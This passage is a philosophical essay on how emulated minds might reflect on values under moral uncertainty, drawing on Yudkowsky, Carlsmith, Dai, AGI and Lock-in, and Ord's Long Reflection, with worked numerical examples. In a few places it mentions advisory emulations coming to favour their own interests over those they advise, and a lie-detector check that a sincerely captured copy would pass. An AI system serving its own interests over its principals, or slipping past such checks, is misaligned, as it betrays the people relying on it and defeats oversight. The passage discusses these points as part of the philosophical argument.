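If spread and muddle are too great, the AI in Yudkowsky's proposal leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or shuts down. He also thought that preventing something should require much less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That is a good reason not to destroy existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to make everyone fill their lives with cheesecake. The same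 caution would suit an emulated person who is thinking of ending minds or removing motives. It helps her less in deciding whether to leave a galaxy unused, because on some moral views that would be a terrible mistake.

### Too many ideal selves

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used to roughly accept that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of her would value. In 2021 he explained why he had come to doubt that the idealised version's values could provide an authoritative standard.

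The example of Fred's diamond makes idealisation look easier than it is, because Fred already has a clear goal and more information only helps him reach it. Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot as clever as they liked and check that the instruction in the slot hadn't changed. People have a tangle of desires, habits and half-accepted principles instead of such a slot, and idealisation has to produce a goal from it.

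Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that isn't conscious and that the being can explain only as a bit like happiness. The being warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. It may have discovered something precious, or it may have become an alien with no more claim on Carlsmith's loyalty than the paperclip robot. Carlsmith can't settle this by asking which of them is right about Carlsmith's values, because the being's values were supposed to define them.

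Ideal reflection may also lead the same person to many different sets of values, since the result could depend on the order in which she receives information. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows the novel would convert her would say that ideal reflection doesn't include reading it, but she would change her answer after reading it.

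A rule against any influence that would have worked whatever its message would exclude an orator who can convince people of anything. It would also seem to exclude the influences that lead people to love their home towns and families, since they would have loved others if they had grown up elsewhere.

The emulated person could choose a method of reflection by her present preferences, but those may conflict, and they aren't beyond criticism. If her favourite method tells her to stop caring about her friends, she has some reason to doubt the method. She could choose the method that her ideal self would choose, but she needs a method to find out who that is. A method isn't justified just because it produces someone who approves of it, since a thoroughly brainwashed person may also believe that she has found the truth. Even if she has ten copies of herself spend a thousand years checking every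 step, she can still ask why she shouldn't use a hundred copies and a million years, and who will check the copies' work.

A realist can reply that the best method is the one most likely to find the moral truth. That gives her a definite target, but she still has to choose a method without having seen it succeed on questions like this one. Scientists can defend their preference for simple theories by pointing to predictions that came true, but nobody has known correct answers to moral questions about galaxies to check a method against.

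Carlsmith's argument shows that "what I would want on reflection" doesn't automatically pick out one set of values, but reflection may still exclude some. He expects hardly any of his possible ideal selves to want to torture cats or spend their resources on eating bricks, so those would be mistakes for him even if the ideal selves agree on little else. Reflection could similarly rule out the worst uses of a galaxy and leave the emulated person with several very different acceptable ones.

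Beyond that point, Carlsmith thinks, a person has to create her values by choosing, and her imagined ideal selves can only advise her. He admits that he can't fully explain how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary. That risk may be tolerable when someone chooses a career, but when one person chooses for a galaxy, the others who must live with her choice have good reason to want a say in it.

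### Whether mistakes correct themselves

Reflection could still converge without a perfect method if people who start with somewhat different or mistaken values tend to correct them. Similarly, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the same place at the bottom. Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to one end point its basin of attraction. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai asked whether human values have a broad basin of this kind.

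Dai was responding to an argument about AI systems that want people to correct them. Such a system might need only a rough idea of what its supervisor wants at first, because it would know that she wants that idea to improve. Dai pointed out that the supervisor might be mistaken about her own values. She might give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, admire people for their moral certainty, or surround herself with advisers who agree with her. The last two are especially harmful because they also make her less able to notice mistakes.

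A toy model shows why the starting point might matter. Let *x* be the distortion in someone's moral thinking, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and suppose each round of reflection changes it to 2*x*², up to a maximum of 1. Someone who starts at 0.4 goes to 0.32, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.01, while someone who starts at 0.6 goes to 0.72 and then to 1. Both reflect in the same way, but the second person's judgment is so distorted that she adds more errors than she removes. The boundary of 0.5 comes from the formula, and nobody knows where it would be for people, or whether they have one.

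One reply to *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* suggested that the basin might be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. A person can be badly wrong about particular values and still recover if she has good general habits of learning, since those are easier to get right and she can see which of them work. Any edit that makes an emulated person less curious about objections is probably in one of the narrow directions. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough, given his generous estimate that about three people were working full-time on the relevant questions.

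Another commenter doubted that there would be only one end point, even inside the basin. People and their AI systems could take a series of steps, each of which everyone approved at the time, and end with a population that lies under electrodes, feels constant pleasure and sees nothing to correct. As a tie-breaker between possible paths, the commenter proposed preferring the one on which people could still survive as hunter-gatherers. That would rule out the electrodes, but it can't be applied to minds without bodies, and it would allow a cruel society as long as its members could survive by hunting and gathering.

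There is little direct evidence about whether moral views converge over such long periods. Philosophers have reflected on population ethics for decades without agreeing, and the wording and order of cases still influence their judgments despite their training. But a few decades of part-time work is a weak test of what a thousand years might achieve. Their disagreement is better evidence that an emulated person shouldn't expect a quick answer than that she will never find one.

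### Instinct as a brake

The exchange about the computer game began when a reader disagreed with Dai's post, which had described moral and philosophical reflection as one of the safety mechanisms built into people. The reader considered reflection "divergent and unsafe" and saw instinct as the check on it. Someone might conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, yet feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered with the questions about the game. Gut feelings developed in a narrow range of situations, and he saw no reason to trust them on whether a player may shut down a saved world that she never means to resume.

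They chose examples that suit their own sides. The golden age is a new theory, but the killing is an old kind of act whose results people have seen many times. Revulsion at it therefore rests on plenty of relevant experience, while the argument for the golden age may have a mistake in any of its steps. The saved game is the opposite case, because the act itself is new and people have little experience on which to base their revulsion.

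An emulated person can therefore let instinct stop her when a clever plan requires her to do something familiar and terrible, even if the plan concerns galaxies. She has less reason to obey it when the act has no close precedent. Instinct also doesn't help her choose what to do instead. As Dai noted, the player can't avoid the risk of doing wrong by always leaving the game on, since the game may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

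### Time, copies and fresh starts

Dai suggested that reflection might be safer if emulated people did it in a familiar and supportive virtual home, with other people for company. Their circumstances wouldn't change suddenly, and powerful outsiders couldn't manipulate them. One AI safety researcher objected that he would often trust people who were in a situation over people who reasoned about it from afar. Another replied that the sheltered people could choose to have any experiences they thought they needed. The first researcher accepted this, but it brings back an earlier problem, since the sheltered people may not be able to learn what an experience is like without letting it change their values.

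The sheltered people might also start reasoning in their own interest. If someone's values are partly selfish, her emulation may care about what happens to itself, possibly more than about what happens to the person it was meant to advise.

An emulated person can use copies of herself to explore dangerous ideas without risking her only self. A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed sending several copies into a locked room to follow a risky line of thought. A supervising copy would read their conclusion only if they all passed a lie-detector test in which they denied having encountered an idea that takes control of whoever thinks it. The test would catch copies who knew that something had gone wrong, but a copy who sincerely believed such an idea would call it an insight and pass.

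Restarting the reflection from the beginning is more useful. The emulated person could rerun her whole reflection a thousand times, just as she could rerun a single verdict to test the effect of wording, and vary only the order in which she reads the arguments. If 990 runs end with the same view, the order hardly affects her conclusion. If the runs split evenly between different views, her conclusion depends heavily on the order, and the view she would have reached in a single run was partly luck.

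Agreement among the runs shows much less about whether the view is right. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the original has a blind spot that leads every copy to the wrong answer. If she has none, each copy has an independent 90 per cent chance of being right. A single copy then has a 63 per cent chance of being right (0.7 × 0.9). A majority of 101 copies is right about 70 per cent of the time, and adding a million more copies doesn't help. If 101 people were each right 63 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right over 99 per cent of the time. Real people share blind spots too, so the benefit of asking them lies somewhere in between.

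### Asking a preserved mind

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is about whether an institution could pursue the same values for millions of years. One of its suggestions is to store emulated people and consult them about future choices. Digital error correction would keep the stored minds from decaying. When a difficult case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy with the original values and teach the copy only what it needed to know. To reduce the influence of the teaching, the institution could start several copies, inform them in different ways, let some advise on how to inform the others, and have them all discuss the case. A majority vote would remove random differences.

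This would preserve the mind, but the mind may have no settled answer. If it is as likely to say yes as no to a question about merged copies, a vote of 1,001 copies will produce a majority, but another vote could easily produce the opposite one. If something in the briefing makes each copy 60 per cent likely to say yes, the majority will say yes almost every time. Voting then makes the briefing's slight influence look like a firm judgment. The institution should therefore check how large the majority is and whether it persists when the briefing changes.

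A copy of someone from this century would need years of education to understand a dispute between minds that divide and merge, and by the end she might no longer judge as the person in storage would. If the institution taught her less, she would keep her old values but wouldn't understand the dispute.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes some of these warning signs, such as copies who can't resolve a disagreement that arose from their different experiences, or who approve of something that less informed versions strongly reject. It predicts that engineers could usually find the cause and adjust the design. If they couldn't, a cautious institution could keep such questions away from its minds and accept a mediocre but safe solution. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, and even technological and social progress, to avoid situations where it is unclear what the original values imply.

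That is a large concession, because the institution would get determinate answers by preventing the questions from arising. *AGI and Lock-in* is about what would be feasible and doesn't recommend this. It also allows that institutions that kept doing philosophy might converge, for instance if some form of moral realism is true. When a choice has no precedent, preserved minds could reliably report what people of their time cared about and found horrifying, but the judgment would be better left to others.

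### Acting before the answers are in

An emulated person who expects reflection to take centuries still has to act in the meantime. She could put off every irreversible step, or weigh each moral theory by her confidence in it and choose the option with the best average. These approaches often lead to the same choice, but they can lead to different ones.

Suppose someone has idle computers that could run minds with long, good lives, and that she couldn't decently end a mind once she had started it. She is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which filling the computers is worth +100, and 40 per cent confident in one on which it is worth −100 because nobody may create people at will. On both theories, creating nobody is worth 0. She can reflect for a year first, but by then someone else will have taken half the computers, so filling the rest will be worth +50 on the first theory and −50 on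 the second.

If she weighs the theories and acts now, the expected value is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

Let *q* be the probability that a year's reflection shows her which theory to accept. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that she creates the minds, worth 50, and a 40 per cent chance that she creates nobody, for an average of 30. If it doesn't, she is as unsure as before, and filling the remaining computers has an expected value of 10. Waiting is therefore worth

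30*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 20*q*.

Waiting is worth more than 20 only if *q*, the chance that reflection will settle the matter, is above one half. If she thinks the chance is 20 per cent, waiting is worth 14, so she would start the minds now if she decided by weighing the values, but would wait if she followed a rule against irreversible steps.

On the weighing approach, the less she expects from reflection, the sooner she should act, so Carlsmith's doubts about convergence would be a reason to hurry. This result is uncomfortable because *q* is a guess about a process nobody has tried, and her 60 per cent might have been 40 if she had read the arguments in a different order. The numbers also assume that she can put the theories on a common scale. If creating the minds were worth −200 on the second theory, and −100 later, acting now would be worth −20, and she should not start on either approach.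 Her calculation is too sensitive to these inputs to justify an irreversible step.

Delaying a decision about a galaxy loses much less, because stars last for billions of years. If a year's wait lowered the stakes from 100 to 99.99 instead of to 50, waiting would be better whenever *q* was above about 1 in 20,000. Even someone who thought reflection would almost certainly fail should then wait a year. The loss could be larger if rivals took the galaxy first.

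She could also divide the resources between theories instead of choosing one. Some philosophers imagine a moral parliament, in which each outlook has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it and the delegates bargain. Suppose there are 20 billion galaxies to divide, and one outlook values *x* galaxies at *x*/(*x* + 1) while another values them at *x*. If 99 galaxies go to the first outlook and the rest to the second, the first gets 99 per cent of its maximum value and the second gets almost all of its own. It therefore makes little difference how confident she is in each.

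Dividing resources between moral outlooks works best when each outlook cares only about its own share. If one outlook fills its galaxies with blissful minds that understand nothing, and another considers such minds an atrocity wherever they are, giving each its own galaxies doesn't resolve the conflict. Some choices can't be divided at all. Someone deciding whether to delete the idle copy, for example, can't respect both views of deletion by deleting 60 per cent of it.

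Consulting other people is slow for a fast mind, but they are more likely than her copies to have different blind spots, and independent judges helped people correct their mistakes about IVF and dialysis. Yudkowsky gave another reason to include everyone when he asked how he would advise programmers whose morals he found appalling but who sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. He couldn't expect them to adopt his values, but he could ask them to consult all of humanity, and they would want the same from him. Few people could object that this procedure was rigged against them, but it might still lead to a bad outcome, because humanity as a whole might share a prejudice it hasn't yet noticed.

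### The price of a long reflection

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should spend a period he called the Long Reflection working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He guessed that this might be worth centuries. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* similarly advises people who might one day control a powerful AI to hand the choice of long-term future to a better decision process instead of deciding themselves. It adds that much of the problem disappears if nobody rushes once the acute danger has passed.

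The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection is a bad idea. Keeping everyone from doing anything irreversible would require something like a world government, with the power to stop any group that had finished reflecting and wanted to leave. He fears that such control could lead to permanent stagnation. The people in charge could always say that the questions were not yet settled, and this would remain true forever if the questions have no single answer.

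The pause would also affect the reflection. People who weren't free to try different ways of living would have to rely mostly on argument, without the experience that corrected many earlier judgments. If they agreed after three centuries, it might be because the arguments were good or because dissenters had learned to keep quiet.

A long pause would harm some people more than others. Someone who values the total number of good lives would lose almost nothing by waiting a few centuries, but a person with a fatal illness that a forbidden technology could have cured would die. If minds are already suffering in computers, they would go on suffering during the pause. A narrower pause could avoid some of this harm by forbidding only the few steps that nobody could undo, such as launching settlers beyond recall or changing everyone's motives at once, and leaving people free to experiment with the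 rest. Even this pause would need an end date or a vote on ending it, fixed before it began, because the people enforcing it might never decide that it was time to stop.
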